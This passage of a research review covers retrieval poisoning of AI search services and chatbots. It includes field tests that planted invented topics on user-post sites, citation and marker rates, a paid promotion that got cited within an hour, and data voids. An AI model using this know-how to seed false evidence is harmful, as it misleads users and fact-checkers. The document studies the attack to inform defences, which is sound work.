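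Most of the practices the policy lists are tricks of presentation or volume, such as hidden text, paid links, mass-produced pages and pages that look different to a search engine than to a visitor. A single readable but false article fits none of these categories well, although the policy's general definition is broad enough to cover one written to deceive. The policy also bars placing outside content on a well-ranked site to exploit its standing, but it exempts forums and other sites designed for users' posts. Any pages Google removes will protect only fact-checkers that search through Google.

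It is too early to say whether the change has worked. Germain's test predates it, and the reports of deception published since then describe incidents, not tests. In Elliott (2026), *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, a ProPublica journalist describes how a company's fictional website and Google's AI answers nearly convinced him that he had missed something major. Dupré (2026), *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI allegation that a man used AI Overviews to pass as an American football player and defraud dozens of women of $1.3 million. The false pages in both cases may be older than the policy. Google is not the only company affected. IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* (2026) concerns a rival search engine. Reliable news about Trump is plentiful, although there may have been little about that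 rumour.

### A disease that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students where language models get their information. In early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts about it and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", one paper stated that it was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

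By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, and others only described discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that chatbots given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. The planted text could therefore reach someone who had never heard of the disease, but it took a long and rather leading conversation.

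Other researchers then cited the condition in a peer-reviewed journal, and she believes this made the models more likely to treat it as real. The preprint server has since removed both papers.

She attributes the answers to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. This is doubtful as a full explanation because the answers appeared within a few months of the first posts, and developers usually need many months to collect data, train a model and release it. Copilot was also part of a search engine, so some of the answers probably came from pages retrieved at the time. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would have helped to tell the two sources apart, which matters because removing the preprints helps only if the answers came from retrieval.

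### Posts tested on ten AI-search platforms

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran the most systematic of these tests in March and April 2026. They studied ten services that search the web and answer with citations. Four are used mainly in English (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six mainly in Chinese.

They first looked for the sites where an attacker would want to publish. They put 120 ordinary questions to each service and recorded 17,211 citations. Twenty websites received 20.5% to 70.8% of the citations, depending on the service. On average, eight of each service's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 such sites, and met low or medium barriers to both at 15.

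Next they invented a technical concept and a product, and chose a real technology debate to take a distinctive position on. Before publishing anything, they asked all ten services about the invented subjects and required that none give a substantive answer. For the debate, they checked that none of their markers already appeared. Markers are made-up phrases, names and figures that are very unlikely to appear in an answer by coincidence. They then published 27 articles, one on each subject at each of nine sites, and asked every service five questions per subject every day for a week.

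Of the 1,004 answers they collected, 17.5% cited one of their articles and 7.5% repeated a marker. Eight services cited the articles on the invented concept. The table covers those eight and counts answers only from the day each service first cited an article.

| Service | Answers counted | Cited a planted article | Repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
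| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |

The combined citation rate was 63%, excluding the days before the first citation and the two services that never cited the articles. Out of all 350 answers planned for the concept, the rate was about 37%.

The two columns of percentages roughly match the two conditions for a flipped verdict. A service must retrieve an article to cite it, so the citation rate is a minimum for P(retrieved) once the article is indexed. The marker rate is a cruder guide to the article's influence after retrieval, because an answer can adopt a false claim without its odd details, or repeat a detail while doubting it. Still, the gap between Doubao and Google AI is much wider for markers than for citations, so a service that often cites planted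 pages does not necessarily repeat their contents.

The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, such as foods, places and entertainment, to see whether the result depended on their choice of subjects. They used only three posts for each topic. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one service's answers. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker.

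### Where the page is published, and what happens after deletion

Germain succeeded with one article on his own website, but Liu and colleagues got no citation within a week from 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site. They wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places and published one of each pair on a site the services cited often and the other on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first in all five pairs. On the other sites, an article appeared after 20 posts at best.

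The two results can both be right. A BBC journalist's personal site probably has a history and links from elsewhere, which a new site lacks. The obscure places also had some existing coverage, whereas nobody else had ranked journalists by hot-dog eating. Selection may also play a part, since a reporter whose hoax is ignored usually has no story. Germain's case therefore shows that one page can be enough, but the WordPress result is a better guide to what an unknown publisher should expect.

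Publishing more posts on one popular site, Sohu, brought more citations in total but fewer per post. One post about an invented topic gained 24 citations across the ten services, and 20 posts gained 128. Each number of posts was tested on a different topic, so differences between topics may explain some of the increase. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the posts.

Doubao cited the articles on the invented concept within a day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. The researchers deleted everything on the eleventh day, but Doubao kept citing the deleted articles until the test ended four days later, and several other services kept citing some of the deleted material. Deleting a planted page therefore does not always end the attack, perhaps because the search service holds a stored copy. A fact-checker could then rely on evidence that its readers can no longer open.

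Companies already sell this kind of publishing as "generative engine optimisation", the practice of getting clients into AI-generated answers. The researchers paid one provider $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes it had placed 13 posts on five sites, using accounts with a history of unrelated commercial posts. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up details. One purchase can't establish how often such services work, but it shows that an attacker needs neither technical skill nor their own accounts. Germain also found companies using similar methods, including a cannabis brand that had got AI answers to describe its sweets as free from side effects.

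The researchers reported their findings to all ten services. Six, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity, acknowledged the findings and indicated that they would take them into account in future development.

### From invented subjects to disputed claims

The field tests show that a false page can pass through real indexing and ranking within a day, and that a few posts are enough if the subject is new and the service already uses the site.

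The results were much weaker when other pages could answer the question. On the real technology debate, only three services cited the planted articles. After the first citation, 18.8% of their answers cited a planted article and 3.5% repeated a marker. Results for the invented product were also weak, at 36.4% and 4.7%, again on three services, although nobody had written about it before. The questions about it asked for comparisons and buying advice, which would bring in genuine pages about rival products. The amount of other material that answers a question may therefore matter more than whether its subject is invented. The researchers don't claim to have isolated the cause, because the three topics differed in several ways.

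The results on invented subjects are hard to apply to fact-checking, since many claims that reach a fact-checker have at least some genuine coverage. Claims without any fall into data voids, where these tests are a closer match. The questions differ too. Someone who asks a chatbot who won a contest assumes that the contest took place, whereas a fact-checker asks whether it did and may search for the organiser or for other reports. None of the field tests ran a dedicated fact-checking system, so they don't show whether planted pages would change its verdicts.

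The tests also lack a good control group, so they can show where an invented detail came from but not why an answer later changed. For example, Germain could have published two similar hoaxes and revealed only one to find out whether press coverage or a fix by the companies removed the claim.

Extending these tests to disputed claims would be harder, for ethical reasons. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, elections and public safety from their experiments, which rules out much of what fact-checkers investigate. A realistic test would have to publish false evidence about a real controversy, which could mislead human readers as well as chatbots.

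## Audits of search engines and chatbots on claims with little reliable coverage

Liu, Hong and colleagues easily got chatbots to cite material about subjects they had invented, because nobody else had written about them. Real subjects can have almost as little coverage when they first enter the news. Within hours, people may search thousands of times for a village, a minor official or a new phrase that only a handful of web pages mention. Auditors have tested working search engines and chatbots with falsehoods already in circulation, and many of the problems they found involved subjects like these. They disagree about how common these problems are and whether anyone causes them deliberately.

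### Data voids and their types

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in May 2018. That month, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) pointed out in *Data Voids* that "basketball" draws many more searches than "underwater basket weaving" and has far more written about it. On a rare query, a search engine ranks whatever matches, however poor. Most voids are harmless because few people run those searches, but they become dangerous when something prompts many people to search for the same thing at once.

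Golebiewski and boyd expanded the report in 2019 and distinguished five types:

- Breaking news creates a void around a name that few people had searched for before. Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, was one such name until a mass shooting at its church in 2017. False claims about the gunman's politics spread before journalists had reported much.
- Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators coin and surround with their own pages before trying to get a journalist or politician to repeat them. One example is "crisis actor", for a performer who supposedly plays the victim of a staged attack.
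- Outdated terms are ones that reliable writers have dropped but some people still search for.
- Fragmented concepts arise when opposing camps use different words for the same thing, so that each wording leads to a separate set of pages.
- Problematic queries are loaded or offensive searches that reliable publishers seldom address.

The first two types matter most for planted evidence, and they need different remedies. After a breaking event, the page that would settle the claim does not exist yet, so rewording the query won't find it. When a claim uses a purpose-made term, the evidence often exists but is worded differently. For example, local reporting on the victims of a shooting refutes the claim that they were actors, but it may never use the phrase "crisis actor". A verifier that searches only for the claim will miss that reporting, but it has a good chance of finding it by searching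 for who the victims were.

Purpose-made terms also cause trouble for defences that count sources. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that the people behind such terms built a collection of material around the term instead of steering searchers to one website. A verifier that counts each page as an independent source would find plenty of agreement.

### From first post to first reliable report

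Nobody appears to have timed the whole sequence for one set of claims, but separate studies have timed parts of it. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, followed rumours about nine news events on Twitter. The median time to resolve a rumour was about two hours for those that proved true and about 14 hours for those that proved false. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016), who built the tracking tool *Hoaxy*, found that the sharing of fact-checks typically lagged the sharing of misinformation by 10 to 20 hours. The table lists these times alongside those from the field tests.

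| Time after the first post | What has typically happened |
|---|---|
| First hours | Only the post, its copies and any pages prepared in advance exist |
| About 2 hours | Half of the rumours that prove true have been resolved |
| About 14 hours | Half of the rumours that prove false have been resolved |
| 10–20 hours | People start to share a fact-check, if there is one |
| Within a day | The quickest AI-search services cite a planted page |
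| 3–5 days | Slower services, including ChatGPT, cite a planted page |
| Months | New models have trained on the reports and fact-checks |

The rows come from different claims, platforms and years, so the table gives only the rough order of events. It also gives too optimistic a picture, because the Twitter figures leave out rumours that nobody resolved or checked, which still lack reliable coverage.

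A planted page and a fact-check can therefore become available at about the same time. But an attacker who invents the rumour can publish the supporting pages before the first post, whereas a journalist can't start checking it until it has spread far enough to notice. Public interest in a news event is usually highest in the first day or two, so many people ask about it while the false pages have little or no competition.

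Before reliable reports appear, the right verdict is often "not enough information". In Du and colleagues' experiments on FEVER, adding fabricated articles reduced accuracy most on claims with that label. The risk remains after the first reliable report, because one true document among ten gives a voting system a margin of only one vote.

Timing also affects audits. NewsGuard, which rates news sites and tracks false claims, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that anyone who repeats its chatbot audits weeks later will probably get different answers, partly because the models will have begun to cite new debunks. That is plausible, but NewsGuard gives no measurements of how quickly the answers improve.

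### People who search to check a story

Data voids can mislead people too. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge recent news articles, some of them false, and encouraged some participants to search online first. In one experiment, those encouraged to search were about 19% more likely to rate a false article as true than those who judged it without searching. The results were consistent across five experiments, including one with articles that were several months old. Fact-checks had had time to appear by then, so the delay in publishing them can't fully explain the effect.

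A browser extension also recorded what some participants saw. The increase in belief was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality sources. Searches that used the false article's headline were more likely to return unreliable sites, probably because those sites had copied the headline. The simplest fact-checkers search in much the same way, using the claim itself as the query.

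Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality outlets. They seem to have taken agreement between pages as confirmation, which is reasonable only if the pages don't copy one another. These experiments predate AI summaries in search results, so participants saw lists of links.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a network of about 150 websites that republish and translate pro-Kremlin material, some under addresses such as NATO.News-Pravda.com. Sadeghi and Blachez (March 2025) reported for NewsGuard, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They described the network as a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots rather than human readers, and said it published 3.6 million articles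 in 2024. Others call this tactic "LLM grooming", which means seeding the web with text in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve it.

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, that chatbots supported such claims in only 5% of answers. They attributed these answers to gaps in reliable coverage and found little evidence of successful grooming.

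| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Material | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found nearly the same rate of chatbots linking to the network. They differ mainly on how the chatbots handled the false claims, and the wording of the prompts could explain much of that difference.

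NewsGuard tests chatbots on each claim with a neutral question from an innocent user, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malign actor's request for help spreading it, for instance by writing an article. Alyukov and colleagues took five prompts from NewsGuard and wrote eight more, three on claims that reputable media had widely debunked and five that closely followed obscure Pravda stories. Some of the 13 prompts were plainly neutral. According to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, one from NewsGuard asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

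If chatbots had repeated the claims in 5% of answers to NewsGuard's innocent prompts and 48% of answers to the other two kinds, the average would be about a third. This hypothetical split shows that both audits could be accurate. NewsGuard defends the harder prompts because some users arrive with an agenda. That's a good reason to test those prompts, but not to average the results with those from neutral questions. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has failed to refuse, but it hasn't necessarily been misled by a planted page. Leading questions test another weakness. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, a 2025 paper, notes that a false assumption in a question can itself steer a model towards an unreliable answer.

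The audits also scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues coded each answer by hand for whether it confirmed the false claim. They say NewsGuard counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it, and had not published its full prompts or coding rules. NewsGuard says it shares prompts and examples with researchers on request.

The choice of chatbots probably mattered too. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 supporting answers that Alyukov and colleagues found, and they did not test Perplexity or Inflection's Pi, the two worst performers in a later NewsGuard audit. Timing is a weaker explanation. NewsGuard says it tests claims in the month they spread, but the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported that the claims in the March audit had circulated at various times since April 2022. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, less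 than seven weeks after NewsGuard's report.

### Seeding or scarcity

Alyukov and colleagues found that all 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow prompts, 14 from prompts taken from NewsGuard and 20 from prompts they had modelled on obscure Pravda stories. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to Pravda. They reasoned that successful grooming would have made chatbots cite Pravda on all kinds of questions. Most of the 34 answers cautioned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation. About ten presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which could mislead a reader almost as much as endorsing the claim would.

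This pattern fits the data-void explanation, but two other features of the results complicate it. The narrow prompts lacked mainstream coverage, but they also closely resembled Pravda stories, which alone could have brought Pravda pages to the top of the results. Alyukov and colleagues did not count the reliable pages available for each prompt, which would have helped to separate the two causes. Almost all the links also came from one chatbot, Copilot. The other three rarely cited the network when given the same questions, so a data void alone isn't enough to explain the links. The chatbot's search engine or its rules for choosing sources must also matter.

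Seeding and scarcity are largely compatible explanations. A planted page needs both an author and a lack of competing pages, and the field tests produced citations by seeding subjects that had no coverage. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, also argues that the two findings are compatible. In Lawfare, NewsGuard's Sadeghi describes how a story can saturate fringe sites and then reach AI systems through a data void.

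Whether Pravda does this deliberately remains disputed. Alyukov and colleagues think it doesn't, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it, while a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure stories. NewsGuard cites John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and one propagandist's boast doesn't establish the network's purpose.

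The number of articles doesn't settle the question either. NewsGuard says the 3.6 million articles spread 207 false claims. That would average about 17,000 articles per claim if every article carried one, but a network that copies news in bulk must also publish a lot of other material. A verifier also reads only a few texts per search, so most of the articles repeating a claim would be redundant.

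The NewsGuard audit can show that chatbots repeated these claims for some combination of curious, biased and hostile users, but not that the chatbots' answers have absorbed millions of articles, as NewsGuard's summary suggests. The Harvard study can show that four chatbots seldom endorsed 13 such claims on one day. Its 416 answers came from only 13 different prompts, and it describes itself as preliminary and says it can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular voids. Neither audit can distinguish claims the chatbots learned in training from claims they retrieved. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found it by searching, but a false answer without a link could come from either source. In the Harvard study, each chatbot decided for itself whether to search the web. Asking every question once with search on and once with it off would have distinguished the two sources.

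### The NPR and NewsGuard test

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test that NPR, the American public radio network, published in August 2026. Two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR sent each question to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot rejected that premise.

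| System | Responses | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | 12 | 6.7% |
| Search engines, first page of links | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| AI summaries above the links | 62 | Not given | Higher than for links |

The chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time, and 7% of their answers counted as failures. Nearly a fifth must have fallen in between, perhaps by challenging part of the story without clearly rejecting it. These unclear answers matter as much as the failures because an automated fact-checker has to return a label.

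NPR counted a chatbot answer as a failure if it did not challenge the story, but a search page failed only if all its relevant links gave false information. The search engines did worse despite this easier test. People using a search engine also have to pick out the accurate link, which participants in a study by Aslett and colleagues often failed to do.

AI summaries performed weakly overall, but the results differed widely between search engines. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. So the overall result doesn't show that summarising search results is necessarily worse than listing them. Microsoft owns both Bing and Copilot, the chatbot that supplied nearly all the Pravda links in the Harvard study, so its systems may have a weakness in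 how they select sources. But the studies were more than a year apart, and neither examined Microsoft's retrieval directly.

Google objected that many of the answers NPR marked as failures still offered useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative. Both points limit what can be concluded from the test about everyday searches. But the queries in a void are rare until an event makes them common, so rare questions are the right ones for measuring this weakness.

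The 7% failure rate doesn't show that chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's 33%, because the claims, questions, chatbots and scoring had all changed. The stories were also about a month old or older when NPR published, so some debunks had probably appeared. Audits also define failure differently. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time and Western ones 24%, but much of the gap came from Chinese chatbots declining to answer. A refusal leaves the user uninformed, which is a different harm from confirming a falsehood.

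Some answers in the NPR test also got their sources wrong. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. A fact-checker that gives extra weight to well-known outlets would need to confirm that the outlet published the item.

### Whether filling a void early works

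The most direct remedy is to publish reliable material before the false pages become established. Controlled experiments suggest this should help. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that poisoning was much less successful after they added more true texts to a question-answering collection, but they chose those texts and inserted them directly.

The best evidence from deployed models comes from *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, by Wack and colleagues, which collected 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3% and left the user unable to tell in the other 16%. They rejected it 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked the story, compared with 76% when nobody had checked it. If each fabrication received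 the same number of answers, these rates imply that only about 30% of the fabrications, or roughly 19, had a fact-check.

Fact-checkers tend to pick stories that have spread widely, and such stories also attract ordinary reporting, which could account for part of the 17-point difference. A stronger test would be to publish fact-checks on a random half of a set of new falsehoods, then ask the models about all of them.

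Wack and colleagues also found signs, in an exploratory analysis, that the benefit came through training data. Models used the vocabulary of published corrections that had appeared before the models' training ended. If that is the main route, a fact-check published today will mainly help models trained later, when the rumour is old. Current models would have to find the correction through search.

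DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 claims over 18 years. The models did poorly without search, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were already online. Giving the models a curated set of PolitiFact summaries more than tripled their average score (macro F1, which weights all six ratings equally). Because the curated set contained the answers, the experiment tests how well models use a good source and provides little evidence about claims nobody has checked. Still, the results suggest that publishing a debunk does not ensure that models will retrieve it. The sources the models found by searching also leaned strongly liberal, so whoever curates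 such a collection would be responsible for its balance.

Chatbots can also miss reliable pages that people can find. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, points out that many leading newspapers sit behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while Russian, Chinese, Turkish and Qatari state media are free to collect. A chatbot could therefore find almost no reliable coverage of a story that a dozen newspapers have debunked. Licensing agreements or free access to fact-checks should help, though FDD does not measure by how much.

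ClaimReview is a standard format that lets publishers tag their fact-checks with the claim, the rating and the fact-checker. It was the main source of fact-checks for Google Search, Bing and Facebook before 2025, according to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), which uses 236,954 of these records. The tags make it easier for software to find a fact-check and match it to a claim, but they don't help journalists write one faster.

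Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to fill voids in advance, show warnings on queries that have no good results, and pass those warnings to chatbots that rely on the search engines. Google has tried such warnings. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data voids and warning banners on Google Search*, checked 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. About 1% produced a warning banner. The banner for low-quality results was especially rare and inconsistent, and it stopped appearing in their data in August 2024. Their classifier found 29 to 58 times as many low-quality voids as Google had marked. This shows that search engines could flag many more voids, but the researchers did not test whether the warnings change what people believe.

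A chatbot can also decline to answer, but the main drawback is that it withholds true answers as well as false ones. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* (2025) reports that refusals in NewsGuard's audits fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, after the chatbots gained web search. The share of answers that repeated false claims roughly doubled to 35%. If all the other answers were debunks, their share rose too, from about half to 65%. Correct and false answers would then have replaced the refusals in nearly equal measure, although the two audits used different claims. A fact-checker that returns "not enough information" when it finds little evidence gives up some correct verdicts to avoid a similar number of false ones.

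Blocking known propaganda sites is quicker than publishing reliable coverage where there is little, but the same material can reappear elsewhere. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's websites after March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. For *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of search results in several languages, annotators judged whether each page supported a Russian propaganda narrative, regardless of who published it. A filter trained on these labels might catch material that has moved to a new site.

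Publishing a debunk early is risky when manipulators have coined a new phrase, because they want journalists to use it and prompt people to search for it. A debunk with the phrase in its headline may rank well against the false pages, but it may also bring them their first large audience. Publishers would reduce that risk by putting the debunk where search engines can find it and promoting it only once people start searching for the phrase. The studies above do not test that tactic.
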